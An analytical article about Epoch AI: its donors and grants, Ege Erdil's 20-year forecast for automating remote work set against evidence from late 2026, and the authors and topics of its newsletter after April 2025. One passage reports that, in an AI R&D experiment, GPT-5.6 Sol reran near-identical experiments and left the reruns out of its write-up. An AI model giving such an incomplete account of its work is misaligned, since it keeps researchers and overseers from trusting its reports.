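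Sevilla was more specific about benchmarks. He said Epoch would own any it developed in future, give AI companies equal access to them, and tell contributors and the public who was paying. Epoch also discloses that it invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, so that it will have more money if AI booms, which is when it thinks its work will matter most. These investments give a formally neutral organisation a financial interest in AI's success, but donors can read about them.

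### What donors did next

Epoch's main donors increased their giving, when they might have been expected to reduce it if they felt deceived. Epoch AI lists the grants, which came from Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). SFF supports work to reduce global catastrophic risks, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

| Date | Donor | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
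| June 2022 | Coefficient Giving | $1,960,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | Coefficient Giving | $188,558 | Research on AI worldviews |
| April 2023 | Coefficient Giving | $6,922,565 | General support |
| April 2024 | Coefficient Giving | $4,132,488 | General support |
| March 2025 | Coefficient Giving | $70,000 | Improvements to FrontierMath |
| April 2025 | Coefficient Giving | $8,500,000 | General support |
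| March 2026 | Coefficient Giving | $2,740,000 | Public tracker of data centres |
| May 2026 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $195,000 | General support |
| July 2026 | Coefficient Giving | $600,000 | Computing budget |
| October 2026 | Coefficient Giving | $22,732,096 | General support |
| October 2026 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $451,000 | General support |

The April 2025 grant is weak evidence, because Epoch doesn't give the day and Coefficient Giving may have decided on the grant before Mechanize launched on April 17. The month may also be unreliable, since Epoch lists another grant, for $4.1 million, under April 2024, while Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* says it was awarded in February 2025.

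The 2026 grants are much better evidence. By then Coefficient Giving had had a year to consider Mechanize, Sevilla's views and Epoch's declared neutrality, and it gave about $26 million, nearly twice its total giving to Epoch before April 2025. It evidently still wanted what Epoch produces. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also made grants. They were far smaller, but the fund's purpose is to reduce catastrophic risk.

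Continued funding doesn't prove that these donors understood Epoch correctly in 2022 or 2023. A donor can feel misled about the past and still decide that the data are worth paying for. Coefficient Giving could also question Epoch privately before it gave, which small donors and newsletter readers could not. And the grants don't show that Epoch has regained the trust of the mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath, who had the best-founded complaint.

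## Who has written the newsletter since, and what they argue

Just after announcing Mechanize, Erdil published another issue of the newsletter. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) put the median date for AI that can do all remote work about 20 years away, with a 30% chance that it would come within ten. Erdil noted that many of his colleagues at Epoch expected it much sooner, so the newsletter's long timelines were already in dispute inside Epoch while he was writing for it.

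### Erdil's 20-year forecast

Erdil first estimated how much AI would earn once it did all remote work. Jobs that people can do from home pay about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States. The US is a quarter of the world economy, which would suggest $30 trillion worldwide. Most other countries have fewer such jobs, so he settled on $20 trillion. To see how fast AI revenue was approaching that level, he used Nvidia's revenue, because nearly every AI developer buys its chips and it publishes its accounts every quarter.

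Nvidia's annualised revenue would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years if it grew at a constant percentage rate, but would take centuries if it kept rising by $20 billion each quarter, as it had since early 2023. Erdil chose a path between the two, in which the growth rate falls by around 30% each time revenue doubles. He cited the internet industry as a precedent, since its revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but has since doubled at most twice more after inflation.

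He reached a similar date by estimating computing power. He assumed that AI would at first need at least as much of it as the brains of the people it replaced, which is about 10^15 operations a second per person. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about a thousand times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at the sort of online research that AI agents do. Erdil expected this lead to keep shrinking as AI took on work that evolution had better prepared people for. If chips kept getting cheaper at the usual rate and the world spent $10 trillion a year on them, AI would have about ten times the computing power of all human brains in 20 years. Comparing AI with all human brains sets a demanding standard, since only a minority of people do remote work.

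A software-only singularity could bring the date much closer, but Erdil still thought one unlikely. He added to his arguments from March, saying that many important algorithmic improvements work only in very large models, so software progress would probably slow if computing power stopped growing. He called these arguments "not very strong". He estimated about a 10% chance that, sometime in the next decade, algorithms would improve ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of computing power no more than doubled.

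### The forecast against the evidence of late 2026

The slowdown in revenue has not happened. In April 2025 Erdil put the whole AI industry's revenue in the low tens of billions of dollars a year. Stewart (2026), writing in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch's separate round-up of its own work, reports that by October 2026 annualised revenue was $65 billion at Anthropic and $40 billion at OpenAI. Even if the industry's revenue was $30 billion in April 2025, that growth is faster than doubling every year. If the two companies' combined revenue only doubled each year from then on, it would reach $20 trillion in 2034, about eleven years before Erdil's median date.

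He was more accurate about revenue per chip. He estimated that the industry earned about $10,000 a year for each H100 or equivalent, roughly the average person's share of world output, and he expected revenue to grow only about as fast as the supply of chips. Nvidia will make the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026, according to an estimate in the September edition of *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026). Dividing Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined revenue by that one year's output gives less than $5,000 a chip. This calculation is crude because it leaves out other companies' AI revenue, older chips and other makers' chips, but it gives no sign that AI has started to earn far more per chip.

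The bigger problem for the forecast is that AI research has sped up. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, November 2026) discusses an investigation of Anthropic by Cotra's colleagues at METR, which evaluates AI systems. Cotra concluded that Anthropic had probably already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. The threshold requires AI capabilities to be improving at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI's contribution to be a plausible cause of the speedup. She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

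A doubling is still far from the tenfold speed-up that Erdil gave a 10% chance, and Cotra's one-year figure depends on a very uncertain assumption. But Erdil also wrote that he didn't expect algorithmic progress to accelerate substantially until AI had automated much of the economy. In Cotra's reading, the acceleration came first. Erdil's long timelines depended on automation coming first, so a median of 2045 now looks too late.

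### The bylines after April 2025

Epoch AI listed the five issues from 2025, out of 37, that were most viewed on its website. The founders wrote two, on DeepSeek's changes to the Transformer and on broad automation. Josh You also wrote two, and Arden Berg and Anson Ho wrote one together. At least three of the five came out before Mechanize launched, and older issues had more time to collect views, so the ranking is a poor guide to who wrote most after April.

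The change is much easier to see in the summer of 2026. Epoch AI lists ten issues from 25 May to 27 August.

| Date | Subject | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May | A possible shortage of computing power | Luke Emberson, Jaime Sevilla |
| 9 June | Control of capital after AGI | Phil Trammell, Anson Ho |
| 11 June | The hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos | Timothée Chauvin, Alexander Barry, Jean-Stanislas Denain, Anson Ho |
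| 17 June | A list of the tasks in AI research | Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon, Anson Ho |
| 24 June | Chinese AI job postings | Cheryl Wu, Jean-Stanislas Denain, Anson Ho |
| 7 July | Debates about futuristic technology | Jean-Stanislas Denain, Anson Ho |
| 22 July | OpenAI's accidental hack of Hugging Face | Alexander Barry |
| 12 August | Financing for AI chips | Campbell Hutcheson |
| 14 August | Questions for benchmarks | Greg Burnham |
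| 27 August | Revenue of AI companies | Josh You, Lynette Bye |

Thirteen people wrote these ten issues. Ho co-wrote five and Denain co-wrote four, and only Barry, Hutcheson and Burnham wrote alone. In the newsletter's first months, most issues had a single author, usually Erdil.

None of the three founders signed any of the ten or any of the essays that Epoch AI sent to subscribers between then and 9 October. Erdil's April issue is the last one known to be by a founder, though a founder could have contributed in the year before May 2026.

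### The later authors' subjects

You had become known in the newsletter for his estimate of ChatGPT's energy use. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later corroborated it, and Google reported a similar figure for Gemini. You's other widely read issue of 2025 was about the computing power used in reinforcement learning for reasoning models. Early that year, AI companies said they could keep increasing this computing power at the same rate for only another year or two before they ran short of chips. Epoch AI took this to mean that the exceptional progress of 2024 and 2025 could soon slow.

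Epoch combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026, above the trend. They mentioned AI's contribution to AI research as a possible cause of faster progress, but cautioned that the score was a single data point.

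By August 2026, Bye and You were writing together about how fast Anthropic and OpenAI were adding revenue and whether they could sustain that pace. They called revenue "AI's most important number". Erdil had also trusted revenue more than benchmarks as a guide to how close AI was to automating work, so the newsletter hardly changed on this point.

Ho's issues cover a wider range of topics. In one, he and Berg examined a US congressional commission's November 2024 proposal for a "Manhattan Project" to build AGI. They estimated that if the government spent on the scale of the original Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme, it could train a model with 10,000 times as much computing power as was used to train GPT-4. The estimate does not address the benefits of such a project.

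Ho then wrote with Trammell about who would control capital after AGI. The subject follows from Barnett's newsletter issue on wages, since the Mechanize founders argued that people would live on what they owned if wages fell.

Sevilla, whose support for faster AI had troubled some of Epoch's supporters, has written mostly about practical limits on the industry. His subjects include training models across scattered data centres, whether AI companies can make a profit and, with Emberson, whether the industry was heading for a "compute crunch". In August, Hutcheson concluded from Anthropic's building plans that financing was unlikely to be the first limit on the growth of computing power.

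Burnham, who runs Epoch's benchmarks, argued that a good benchmark should answer a larger question than whether AI can do one specific task. In September, Venkat Somala and Bye wrote about American export controls, which were also the subject of Erdil's first issue. They found that the controls limited Huawei's ability both to make better chips and to make more of them, the two ways it could catch up with Nvidia. Huawei was on course to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

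### Research and growth, before and after

Erdil and Barnett's argument against a software-only singularity relied on a figure borrowed from American manufacturing. Ho and Whitfill later made this kind of weakness their main point. They argued that the whole debate about an intelligence explosion rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve the evidence. Erdil had similarly called his own arguments weak, though he still gave odds.

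Denain, Kwon and Ho divide the work of a leading AI company's researchers into six categories and more than sixty tasks in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, which is named after the US government's database of occupations. They rate each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. A list drawn from AI research itself is a clear improvement on Erdil and Barnett's example of medical scientists. The ratings are the writers' own judgements, and they present the list as a first attempt.

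By October 2026 Epoch had run an experiment, which Owen and Bye (2026) described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. The researchers gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a new technique for the later stages of training. They compared the results with a method in which an AI learns from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had recently published that method, and neither model had seen it.

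Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it also slowed training, and adjusting for that lowers the figure to 15%. Both models reran nearly identical experiments, which made it more likely that they would get a good score by chance. Sol's write-up omitted the reruns. Newer models that had probably seen the published paper in training also failed to match the human method, so a lack of ideas was not the only obstacle.

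This result supports Erdil's view that a researcher's job is much harder to automate than coding. But it comes from one task, and Owen and Bye stressed that recent models did far better than models from a year earlier would have done. Their result is also compatible with Cotra's, because an AI that can't complete a research project alone may still make the people who use it much faster. Erdil and Barnett seem to have misjudged that speedup.

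Erdil had also claimed that AI research would be about as hard to automate as remote work in general. Kelly Hong and Burnham provided some evidence on this by giving six models 11 tasks from Epoch's own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that no model reliably met Epoch's standards. The best models did well on coding and data analysis but poorly at designing experiments and interpreting results. A second round in November included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and again none met the standard. The models therefore fell short at both research and office work, but the two tests used different scales, so they can't show which kind of work AI will master first.

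The later authors' estimates of computing power are much larger than Erdil's. He counted the equivalent of about four million H100s in the world's data centres at the end of 2024, and on his assumptions one H100 does about as much computing as one brain. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) starts from projected shipments of memory chips, which limit how many AI chips manufacturers can make. Li estimated that chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million of the most capable agents at once. Because agents don't sleep, they could work as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees. Li left open whether there would be enough demand for them. But if the agents are good enough, a lack of chips should stop being the main obstacle to automating office work long before 2045.

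Denain and Ho are more sceptical of explosive growth than Erdil, who found it quite plausible once automation and investment had spread across the whole economy. They questioned whether capable AI would by itself transform the world. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), they argued in their July issue that people who predict nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft often assume very capable AI is enough, and give little thought to how hard such things are to build. Denain and Ho proposed working through the engineering with explicit assumptions about what the AI could do. Erdil had similarly insisted that intelligence needs chips, data and other inputs, though he applied the point mainly to AI research.

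When Erdil left, the newsletter lost the thesis he had argued across many of its issues, that broad automation would matter most and would take decades. None of the later authors discussed here has taken up that forecast. They share his interest in revenue, chips and bottlenecks, but it no longer reliably leads them to sceptical conclusions. For instance, David Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given level of AI performance was falling about 13-fold a year, faster than for any other transformative technology they compared. Lambert (2026) introduced his conversation with Denain, *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, by saying how uncertain they both were about where AI is heading.

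### The newsletter's name

In early December 2026, the newest issue on the Gradient Updates page of Epoch's website was still You and Bye's from 27 August. But Epoch had not dropped the name. In October it filed the essays by Li and Bye and by Owen and Bye under Gradient Updates on Substack, which delivers the newsletter by email. Its website menu also still labelled the Gradient Updates page "Newsletter".

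Epoch did change how it publishes the essays. Both October essays summarize longer reports on its website. Owen is the sole author of the full version of *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), which the website classes as a report, and Bye shares the byline only on the summary. On 18 November, the ten newest items in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* were reports, short data studies and a topic overview, with no newsletter issues.

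In July, Epoch was still attaching its usual disclaimer to Gradient Updates, but readers can no longer assume that a summary of an Epoch report in the newsletter reflects only its authors' opinions.
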